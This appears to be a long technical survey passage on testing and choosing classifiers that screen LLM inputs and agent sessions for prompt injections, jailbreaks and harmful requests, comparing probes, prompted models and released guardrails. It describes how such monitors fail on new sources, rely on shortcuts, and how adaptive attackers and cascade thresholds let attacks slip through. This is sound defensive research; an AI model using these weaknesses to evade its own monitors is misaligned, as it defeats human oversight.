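Leave-one-dataset-out testing replaces the random split with a split by source:

1. Group the texts by source. Merge datasets that share a template, and delete texts that occur in more than one group.
2. Set one group aside and train the classifier on all the others.
3. Choose every setting, including the threshold, without looking at the group set aside.
4. Run the classifier on that group.
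5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each group has been the test set once.
6. Report the result for each group and a combined figure, next to the result of ordinary cross-validation on the same texts.

With K groups, this takes K rounds of training. Each round took minutes for Fomin's probes, but fine-tuning a large model K times could take too much compute.

Leaving out a dataset does not remove copies of its texts from the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and all the duplicates were benign. Deleting them would probably have made the benign datasets harder and widened the gap.

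The third step is easy to get wrong. Fomin compared the four LLMs at whichever layer gave each one the best accuracy on left-out datasets. This uses the test data to choose the layer, so the scores are probably a little too high.

A dataset with only one class has no AUROC, and its accuracy is the recall if all its texts are malicious, or one minus the false-positive rate if all are benign. Fomin calculated the overall AUROC of 0.912 by pooling the scores from all rounds, so a positive scored by one probe is compared with negatives scored by others. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when both rank their own test set well. Within the datasets with both classes, AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on safeguard, so ranking was also poor within some datasets.

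### How large the gap was

All four LLMs had an AUROC above 0.99 in cross-validation, but it fell on datasets left out of training. The drop ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B, and was 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Six of the datasets have an official test set, so results can be compared one dataset at a time. The table gives the Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Official test set, same source in training | Source left out of training | Gap in points |
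|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The gap for deepset could easily be due to chance, since its test set has only 116 prompts.

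Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gaps, because two of the largest are on datasets with both classes. The weighted average gap was 12.5 points over the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is nearly all malicious. A mixed dataset can also contain shortcuts, for instance if its malicious and benign examples came from different sources. The gap in the overall figures is smaller partly because some benign sources are easy to classify whether or not they were in the training data. Accuracy on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, was 99.6% even when it was left out.

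An average over datasets is also a poor guide to performance on any particular new source. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the malicious instruction is in a tool's reply, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Results for the same LLM also depended heavily on which token the probe read. Moving the Llama probe from the last token of the user's message to the last token of the whole prompt raised recall on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%.

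The performance of fine-tuned classifiers also depends on the source of their training data. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small language model on one dataset of safe and unsafe prompts at a time and tested it on three. The table shows F1 for their plain baseline with 86 million weights.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
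|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.4 | 75.0 | 57.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.1 | 87.2 | 57.9 |
| ToxicChat | 72.8 | 65.1 | 76.6 |

F1 changes with prevalence, so scores are fairly compared only within a column, where the test set stays the same. Training on the test set's own source raised F1 by 6 to 22 points. Some of that gain may come from learning how the source was labelled rather than what its texts are like. If two teams define "unsafe" differently, a classifier that has learned one team's definition perfectly will still make mistakes on the other's data. A leave-one-dataset-out test can't separate this kind of concept shift from a failure to recognise unfamiliar text.

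### Leaving out a category, a period or a language

The procedure can use groups other than datasets. The best choice depends on what is likely to be new when the classifier is deployed.

A developer who worries about new kinds of attack can leave a whole category of datasets out of training. When Fomin did this, overall accuracy fell 2.6 points further than when single datasets were left out. Accuracy on most categories hardly changed, but on plain harmful requests it dropped from 71.1% to 44.6%. That category had only two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and their activations were similar, so training on one had presumably helped with the other.

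Leaving out a category but keeping its source is a much weaker test. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on all jailbreak types but one and tested it on the missing type. AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 for all five types, and recall was at least 92%. However, nearly all the prompts, including every harmless one, came from a single collection, so the classifier could use the same features of that collection in training and testing. A model had also assigned most of the type labels, with just over 80% accuracy, so some prompts of the missing type probably stayed in the training data.

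Category averages can also hide large differences between sources. When one dataset at a time was left out of training, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain plain harmful requests.

**Periods.** Training on older texts and testing on newer ones most closely matches how most classifiers are used. A classifier trained on recent texts can also be tested on older ones, as Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) did in *ParsHate*. They collected 1,000 Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022 and had three people label each one as hateful or not. They then used these tweets to test a Llama 3 model that had been fine-tuned on other tweets, from 2020 to early 2023.

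| F1 by year of the tweets | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, trained on 2020–2023 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 65.2 | 81.3 | 90.9 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3, trained on all ten years | 64.0 | 66.9 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 59.9 | 56.4 | 50.6 | 82.3 | 69.7 | 90.6 |

The first classifier averaged 87 on the three late years and 60 on the three early ones, a drop of 27 points. Not all of the drop is due to the passage of time, since the early tweets seem to be harder to classify. The second classifier, which had trained on early tweets, still dropped by 16 points, and GPT-5, which had no training on the task, dropped by 25. The early tweets had a more varied vocabulary, and hateful tweets were less than half as common in 2013 as in the peak year, which tends to lower F1. Perhaps 11 of the 27 points, the difference between the two classifiers'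 drops, come from the missing early training data, but this estimate is rough because each year had only about 200 test tweets.

Other time splits show smaller losses. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) sorted scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. They trained classifiers on all abstracts up to a cut-off, tested them on each later period, and repeated this with successive cut-offs. Most classifiers lost about 3 points of AUROC on later periods, but two lost 6.5 and 7.3. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) used a Llama 3.1 model to classify articles for a measure of economic policy uncertainty. The model's F1 was 77.2 on a time split and 77.5 on a random split, but the two test sets contained different articles.

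Time splits are a weaker test of classifiers built on language models when the models' training data run past the split. Holzinger and Colletti represented the abstracts with fixed, pretrained language models that had already learned vocabulary from after the early cut-offs. A classifier trained on labels up to 2005 was therefore not limited to what anyone could have known in 2005.

**Languages.** *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) trained a guardrail, a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system, on 13 languages. Its average F1 was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven languages it had not trained on. The test sets in the other languages were machine translations of the same English benchmarks, so the topics and style of the requests stayed the same. The same guardrail scored 56.8 on a safety dataset collected to reflect local cultures. *UbuntuGuard* (2026),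 a benchmark for African languages, also found that guardrails scored highest in English and warns that English scores do not carry over to languages with little training data.

### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin tested whether a probe could recognise the datasets by training a second classifier on the activations to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right for 89.1% of prompts from the activations that the main probe used, and for 96.6% from another representation of the activations. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about the dataset, but this does not prove that the attack probe used it.

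That second representation came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any one token. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Researchers use these features because each ideally represents one recognisable concept, such as role play, whereas a single number in the original activations usually mixes several.

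Fomin trained a linear probe on these features and measured how much each feature's coefficient depended on any one dataset. If w(j) is the coefficient of feature j after training on all datasets, and w(j, −i) is its coefficient after training without dataset i, the coefficient retention is

r(j) = the smallest value of w(j, −i) / w(j) over all datasets i.

A value near 1 means that the feature's weight stays about the same whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means that the weight comes almost entirely from one dataset, and a negative value means that the weight changes sign when that dataset is left out.

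Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts. Eight were hardly more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones. The other six did separate the classes in the full pool, so comparing how often they were active in each class would not have flagged them. One of these six kept only 3% of its coefficient when jayavibhav was left out of training. On Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the top 50 were shortcuts. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and the Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

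A feature can have low retention without being an artefact. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset named, and it supplied nearly all the password-extraction attacks. A feature that genuinely detected attempts to extract a password would therefore also lose most of its weight without mosscap. The measure finds features that depend on one source, but someone still has to look at examples to see whether each feature responds to formatting or to a real attack.

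If the shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should narrow it. Fomin set all 14 features to zero and repeated the test on left-out datasets, but mean AUROC on the mixed datasets barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866. With so many features, the probe can rely on others that carry much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and the experiment provides no evidence that these 14 do.

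Fomin's second experiment removed more from every vector, deleting the 16 directions in the original activations that best predicted the dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy should have risen if the deleted directions had carried only information about the source. Recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The most likely explanation is that some of the directions help to identify both the dataset and the attack, which makes sense if each kind of attack comes mostly from its own dataset.

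A more modest use of retention is to explain individual decisions. In a linear probe, a feature's contribution to the score is its activation times its coefficient. Multiplying this contribution by the feature's retention ranks source-dependent features lower. This reweighting changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, but nobody has yet checked whether people find the new lists more helpful.

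### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, all but the last of them on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | How it works | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | trains features from which a second network cannot tell the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | deletes the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
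| Weighting by dataset size | gives each prompt a weight of 1/n, where n is the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by size | uses a weight of 1/√n | −0.5 |
| Weighting by category | gives each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | gives both classes equal weight, overall or within each dataset | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing shortcuts | sets 22 shortcut features to zero, on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

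None of these comes close to making up the loss. Adversarial training was also unstable. It raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA but lowered it by 9 on mosscap, and the results varied with the random seed. The failure of class balancing is the least surprising, because the probe already gave the classes equal weight, and balancing the totals still leaves some datasets with only one class. Weighting can't help much with those datasets either, since a dataset with no benign prompts has none to give more weight.

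These results cover one benchmark, and Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively. They are good evidence that reweighting is not a quick fix, but weaker evidence against adversarial training, which may work better with different settings. All seven remedies use only the data already in the pool. Adding benign texts in the same formats as the attacks would address the problem more directly.

### Released guardrails and the wording of a prompt

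A probe that loses 8 points of AUROC on new sources may still be better than the available alternatives. Fomin compared the probe with PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, two guardrails from Meta, and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The table shows recall in percent, with the probe's threshold set for each comparison so that both classifiers have the same false-positive rate on benign datasets.

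| False-positive rate | Classifier | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| 3.0% | LlamaGuard | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| 4.4% | Prompted Llama | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

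According to Fomin's summary, the probe outperformed all three other detectors on indirect injections, which are hidden in emails, documents or tool output. The table supports this for LlamaGuard and the prompted Llama, but PromptGuard 2, at its own much stricter false-positive rate, caught nearly twice as many as the probe. Low false-positive rates often matter most when the class is rare. The probe has a clear advantage in reading an agent's tool calls, which neither Meta guardrail can process. At a false-positive rate of 4.4%, it caught 94.5% of attacks delivered through a tool's reply, compared with 21.5% for the prompted Llama.

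Two other released detectors, both fine-tuned to find prompt injections, failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of benign prompts but only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught almost every attack but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts, so its flags do little to distinguish attacks from benign prompts.

The comparison is not entirely even. Fomin set the probe's thresholds using benign test data, which a real user would not have. The released guardrails, meanwhile, may have trained on some of these public datasets, and outsiders cannot retrain them with a source left out. Testing on newly written prompts is a partial substitute. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that nine guardrails were all less accurate on new prompts than on public ones, by 6.5 to 57.2 points, although the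 new prompts were also more often harmful.

The prompted Llama might also have done better or worse with different instructions. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the instructions and ran each on 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and benign texts. The last column shows the precision each version would have if 2% of texts were attacks.

| Instructions | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
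|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% | 49% |
| Gives three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 21% |
| Assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 9% |
| Probe, for comparison | 68.2% | 3.4% | 29% |

With the same model and the same texts, recall varies more than eightfold across versions of the prompt. The security analyst version would look best in a test on attacks alone, but it flagged 91.1% of the benign emails from BIPIA. The version that names the threat has the highest precision. The probe, at its own rate, catches more attacks, by about the number expected from a looser threshold. A fifth version asked the model to reason before answering, but on attacks its output always ended before the verdict, so the code could not read an answer.

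### What a left-out source cannot stand in for

The result of a leave-one-dataset-out test depends on which datasets are in the pool. If several were built the same way, leaving one out still leaves similar datasets in training, and the test will be too easy. If all of them are unlike the texts that real users send, the test could overestimate or underestimate performance on those texts. Fomin suggests choosing datasets that cover different kinds of attack and formats, and using the dataset-identity classifier to check how distinct they are.

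A good AUROC on left-out sources does not guarantee that a threshold chosen on one dataset will work on another. The best threshold for Fomin's probe varied from 0.01 to 0.73 across the six mixed datasets. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues set the threshold of one jailbreak detector to flag 5% of benign prompts from a curated dataset. At that threshold, the detector flagged between 12% and 27% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the LLM.

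The test also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the classifier. A left-out dataset contains attacks written without knowledge of the classifier, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a failed prompt until it works. Fomin makes no claim about such attackers and points to Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

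## Choosing between prompting, fine-tuning and probing

In Fomin's comparison, the probe caught more indirect injections than LlamaGuard or the prompted Llama but fewer plain harmful requests, so no design was best at everything. The right choice depends on how many labelled examples a developer has, how many classes there are, how much each classification can cost, and how much the target data will differ from the source data.

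### How many labels a trained classifier needs

A prompted classifier can start work without any labelled examples. A fine-tuned classifier often starts out worse and improves as the developer adds labels. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels it takes to overtake a prompted classifier, the typed decision model Jev. They compared it with three trained classifiers:

- DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, which is a fairly small language model that turns a text into a vector instead of continuing it;
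- Qwen3.5-4B, an LLM with four billion weights, tuned through an adapter (a small set of added weights);
- a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs.

The five datasets are public and in English. CLINC150 and HWU64 contain requests to a digital assistant, TREC-6 contains questions sorted by type, FPB contains sentences from financial news sorted by sentiment, and HateXplain contains posts sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. Iqbal and colleagues trained each classifier on random subsets of increasing size, with several per size. They counted a classifier as overtaking Jev at the smallest size where the whole 95% interval for the difference in macro-F1 (the classifier's minus Jev's) was above zero. Because they tried only a few sizes, the table gives ranges rather than exact sizes.

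| Dataset | Classes | Jev's macro-F1 | Labels DeBERTa needs | Labels Qwen with an adapter needs | Labels word frequencies need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 0.514 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer | 500–1,000 |
| FPB | 3 | 0.752 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer | not reached |
| TREC-6 | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 | not reached |
| HWU64 | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 | not reached |
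| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.978 | not reached | 500–2,500 | not reached |

DeBERTa never clearly overtook Jev on CLINC150. With all 14,939 training examples it was 0.4 points ahead, and the interval included zero.

The number of labels needed rises with the number of classes, and Iqbal and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't distinguish between. The first is that more classes mean fewer examples of each, since 2,500 labels give 833 examples per class on a three-class task but only 17 on CLINC150. The second is that Jev leaves much less room for improvement on CLINC150 than on HateXplain, where its macro-F1 is barely above 0.5.

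Training on too few labels can work much worse than using no labels. With 100 labeled examples, DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev on CLINC150, where 50 of the 150 classes had no training example. Qwen with an adapter, trained on the same examples, scored only 2.6 points below Jev. Qwen can already use the names and descriptions of the classes, so it doesn't have to learn every class from examples.

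Some of DeBERTa's trouble at medium budgets probably came from stopping training too early. With 2,500 labels on CLINC150, it classified 82% of the test texts correctly, but its average confidence was only 32%. Its settings also came from a large labelled development set, which a developer with 100 labels would not have. Iqbal and colleagues therefore reran the experiment, setting aside a fifth of each budget for choosing settings and training until results stopped improving. DeBERTa did much better at medium budgets on the two assistant datasets, but its ranges in the table stayed the same. Qwen lost its narrow lead on CLINC150 and only matched Jev.

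These figures compare accuracy without any shift, because the training and test texts came from the same datasets. That favors the trained classifiers, which would probably lose more accuracy than the prompted model on texts from a new source. (When Iqbal and colleagues simulated moderate changes in class frequencies, the changes affected Jev and DeBERTa to a similar degree.) The test texts are public, though, so the prompted model may have seen some of them in training.

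The two assistant datasets were also easier than a real service would be. Each system chose among 18 to 22 intents that always included the right one, whereas a real service would first have to find the right group of intents. When Iqbal and colleagues used a simple classifier for that step, it picked the wrong group for 6% to 7% of requests, and every system lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy. On the requests assigned to the wrong group, DeBERTa's average confidence was between 42% and 51%, while that of the LLM-based systems was between 70% and 84%. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch more of DeBERTa's errors than of the LLM-based systems' errors.

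Trying another prompt is worthwhile before paying for labels. Qwen3.5-4B without an adapter had a macro-F1 of 63.5 on FPB in one prompt format and 73.1 in a plain multiple-choice format. Buying a model that a vendor has trained for general classification is less certain to help. Nimble-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with an adapter trained for this purpose, scored 12 points lower on FPB than Qwen3.5-9B alone and labelled half of the neutral sentences as positive.

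### Labels from a related task

A developer who has no labels for a task may be able to fine-tune on a similar task that has plenty. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on synthetic conversations labelled for whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They then tested the models on records of AI agents at work, with a new prompt that asked whether the agent had done anything dangerous that nobody had requested. Training on the cyberattack conversations gave 75% of the improvement from training on the agent records themselves. Cyberattack examples also helped when some agent records were available for training, even at a ratio of 14 to 1.

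However, a model tuned this way may stop following its prompt. Martin and Roger trained a model to detect harmful requests, then asked it whether the user was French. It had answered this question correctly before the training, but now, on conversations like those in its training data, it kept answering "yes" when the request was harmful. A second round of training on ordinary instructions largely fixed this and reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly. The problem matters most when a classifier's label definitions will change while the texts stay the same, as with RedNote's policy change.

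### Moving a trained detector to a new benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues tested how well detectors of hijacked agents work on data from a new source. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, agents handle tasks such as travel booking and banking while attackers plant instructions in the tool outputs. The test set had 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones. The table shows AUROC for three of the detectors and for AlignmentCheck, the prompted classifier, using Llama 3.3 70B.

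| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool use | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Neural network on tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Word frequencies in the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck, not trained on either | 0.856 | 0.930 | – |

All five trained detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on the new benchmark, no better than guessing. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the task was learnable.

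The word-frequency detector learned to treat the token "2026" as a sign of safety because it occurs in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions in AgentDrift's training data but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A detector can therefore be nearly perfect on either benchmark without learning anything about how hijacked agents behave.

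AlignmentCheck reads only the user's request and the agent's actions, so it can't use these attack phrases when they appear in a tool's output. This may be why it transferred, although the experiment doesn't prove it. The 0.930 may also be somewhat inflated, because Meta, which released the prompt, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

The trained detectors also faced an unusually hard test, because they learned from one synthetic benchmark and were tested on another that had different tools, different attacks and a different definition of a successful attack. Fomin's probes, which learned from many datasets, lost far less performance on new sources. The detectors' larger drop is therefore strong evidence against training on a single benchmark, but weaker evidence against training in general.

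A classifier can rank sessions well on a new source and still produce mostly false alerts. If 2% of sessions were attacked, AlignmentCheck's own decision rule would have a precision of 0.096 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, the precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo but only 0.054 on AgentDrift, where this version flagged 31% of harmless sessions.

### What a probe learns from a narrow training set

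Probes may seem less exposed to shortcuts because they read the activations of an LLM that already understands the text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for harmful prompts use that understanding. They trained each probe on last-token activations from one set of harmless prompts and one set of malicious prompts, with at most 500 prompts from each.

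The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the two datasets they were trained on, but did much worse on new datasets. For example, one probe on Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and ForbiddenQuestions, a set of malicious questions. It caught 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless ones in Dolly. Since the two rates are close, a different threshold would probably not have fixed the problem.

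Three further tests looked at what the probes had learned instead. In the first, a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original sets. A probe could therefore have done well on those sets from wording alone, although this test doesn't show whether the probes actually relied on it.

In a second, more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that recognised harm should have let these prompts through, but the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the share fell to 4%. The probes therefore relied heavily on how malicious prompts are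 phrased. Some replacements were odd because GPT-4o had been told to choose similar-sounding words, but that seems unlikely to explain why rephrasing helped so much.

The third test used harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Three of the underlying LLMs, when prompted to judge whether a text was safe, were at least 96.5% accurate on each of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. But these datasets are the easy cases, and Wang and colleagues don't report the prompted models' accuracy on the cleaned prompts or the questions with alarming words.

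More varied training data make a large difference. Fomin's probe caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench when those datasets were left out of training, compared with 7.5% and 15.2% for the probe trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions. The two studies differ in other ways, such as the layer their probes read, but Wang and colleagues got similarly poor results from early, middle and late layers.

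Probes can also beat prompted models when the test data resemble the probes' training data. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes outperformed larger prompted LLMs, including GPT-4o-mini, on the test set of WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Nobody had tuned the LLMs for WildGuardMix or worked much on the prompt they were given.

Prompting and probing can also be combined. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested this with 13 datasets and three model families. After the user's message, they added an instruction to classify the input, and they trained the probe on the activations that followed the instruction. This raised AUROC on datasets left out of training by up to about 4 points, while unrelated instructions helped little. The method adds little compute because the LLM processes only a few extra tokens and can reuse its computation for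 the message.

### From short inputs to long ones

Developers can anticipate some shifts, such as a change in prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, with a request placed before, after or within large amounts of code. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much, so they looked for a probe design that would generalize from short prompts to long ones.

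The designs differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. Let y(j) be the vector for token j after some processing, and let v and q be learned vectors. Leaving out constants, the main options are:

- **Mean:** the average of v·y(j) over all tokens.
- **Attention:** a weighted average of v·y(j), with weights proportional to exp(q·y(j)), so that tokens the probe has learned to look for count more.
- **MultiMax:** the highest value of v·y(j) for any single token.
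- **Rolling windows:** the attention average within each stretch of ten tokens, and then the highest of these averages.

The last three use several pairs of v and q (or several v for MultiMax) and combine the results. The mean is also the simplest in that it skips the processing and uses the raw activations.

Taking the maximum score across tokens keeps a short request from being diluted in a long document, but it also makes false positives more likely as prompts get longer. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold once in ten million times, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens will almost never trigger the probe, but one of 900,000 tokens will trigger it about 9% of the time. Averaging scores over ten tokens makes a single odd token less likely to trigger the probe.

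The table shows the results in percent. The disguised attacks are short requests that Gemini rewrote as part of a story. The last column is a weighted error over all the test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
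| Mean probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4 | 0.2 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The rolling-window probe gets most of the benefit of training on long prompts without requiring that training. Prompting can do badly on long inputs: Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks. The larger Flash model has the lowest error in the table, and its biggest advantage is on disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the LLMs, but that probe's error was 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's. The margins of error are wide, so small differences in the last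 column may be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the two designs in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt and decides alone when the score is very low or very high, while prompts that score between two thresholds go to the LLM. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, and they estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The reduction in error is uncertain, because they chose the best cascades on the test data and the margins of error overlap. The saving is much more certain, since the LLM reads only a small share of the traffic. But an attack that gets a very low score from the probe never reaches the LLM, so the lower threshold limits the recall of the whole system.

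### Classifiers that model the text given the label

Most trained classifiers learn p(y | x), the probability of a class given the text, and are called discriminative. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the text given the class, and then applies Bayes' theorem. In Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, the text version is a small language model with a special token for each class. During training, the token for the correct class comes first, and the model learns to predict the text that follows. To classify a new text, one runs the model once per class and picks the class with the highest value of

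log p(y) + Σ log p(x(i) | earlier tokens, y),

where the sum runs over the tokens x(i) of the text. The class prior is a separate term, so if only the class frequencies change, one can replace p(y) and leave the model alone.

A generative classifier may rely less on shortcuts because it has to predict every word, including the words that really determine the label, even when a shortcut already gives the right answer. A discriminative classifier that gets most of its training examples right through a shortcut has little left to learn from them, because its error on them is already close to zero. Li and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly each training example still changed the weights. Examples that fit the shortcut soon stopped affecting the discriminative model, while their effect on the generative model stayed about the same.

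Their only text dataset was CivilComments, which contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. A classifier can use mentions of a demographic group as a shortcut for predicting toxicity, so they report accuracy on the worst-classified group of comments as well as overall accuracy.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 90.6% | 53.3% |
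| The same, with equal numbers from each class | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Discriminative, same architecture as the generative one | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The third row is the cleanest comparison because only the training objective differs, and it supports the argument about shortcuts. The practical case for the generative classifier is much weaker, because balancing the classes brings the encoder within about 3 points of it on the worst group and lowers overall accuracy by half a point instead of 11.

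Li and colleagues also found in simulations that the generative classifier did better than the other approach when the real signal was very consistent, but worse, both with and without shift, when they made that signal noisier. Toxicity is often a matter of judgement, which may be one reason for the low overall accuracy on CivilComments.

The number of labels matters here too. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on nine text datasets with different amounts of training data. With 12-layer models, the generative classifiers did better than the encoder when labels were few. With one-layer models, every approach was close to guessing when labels were few, and only the encoder improved as the data grew. The models in both papers were trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much of either result holds for pretrained LLMs.

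### Which design suits which conditions

**Prompting** suits tasks with few or no labels, many classes, or definitions that change often, because a developer can edit the prompt in minutes. It is also a sensible first choice when the source of the target data is unknown, though AlignmentCheck is only one example and its precision was poor. The main drawback is the price of an LLM call for every text, which can double the cost of a chatbot if the classifier is as large as the chatbot.

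**Fine-tuning an LLM with an adapter** is worth considering once a few hundred labels are available. Iqbal and colleagues found that an adapter trained on 500 labels improved Qwen3.5-4B on all five datasets, by 3 to 22 points. The adapted model beat Jev on hate speech and financial sentiment and was no more than 0.8 points behind on the other three. Since a reliable test set already takes hundreds of labels, collecting 500 more for training will often be feasible. If the target data may come from several sources, the training labels should too.

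**Fine-tuning an encoder** makes most sense when there are few classes, at least several hundred labeled examples and a stable data source. An encoder needs more labeled examples than an LLM with an adapter, but it is smaller, so it runs faster and costs less. With dozens of classes, it may need thousands of labeled examples to match a prompted model.

**Probing** is best when there are too many texts to run a second LLM on and the developer can read the activations of the LLM that already processes them, which rules out most models behind a commercial interface. The training set needs harmless texts that are phrased like the harmful ones, and the probe should detect a short harmful passage in a long input. If false alarms are a serious problem, a prompted LLM can check the uncertain cases.

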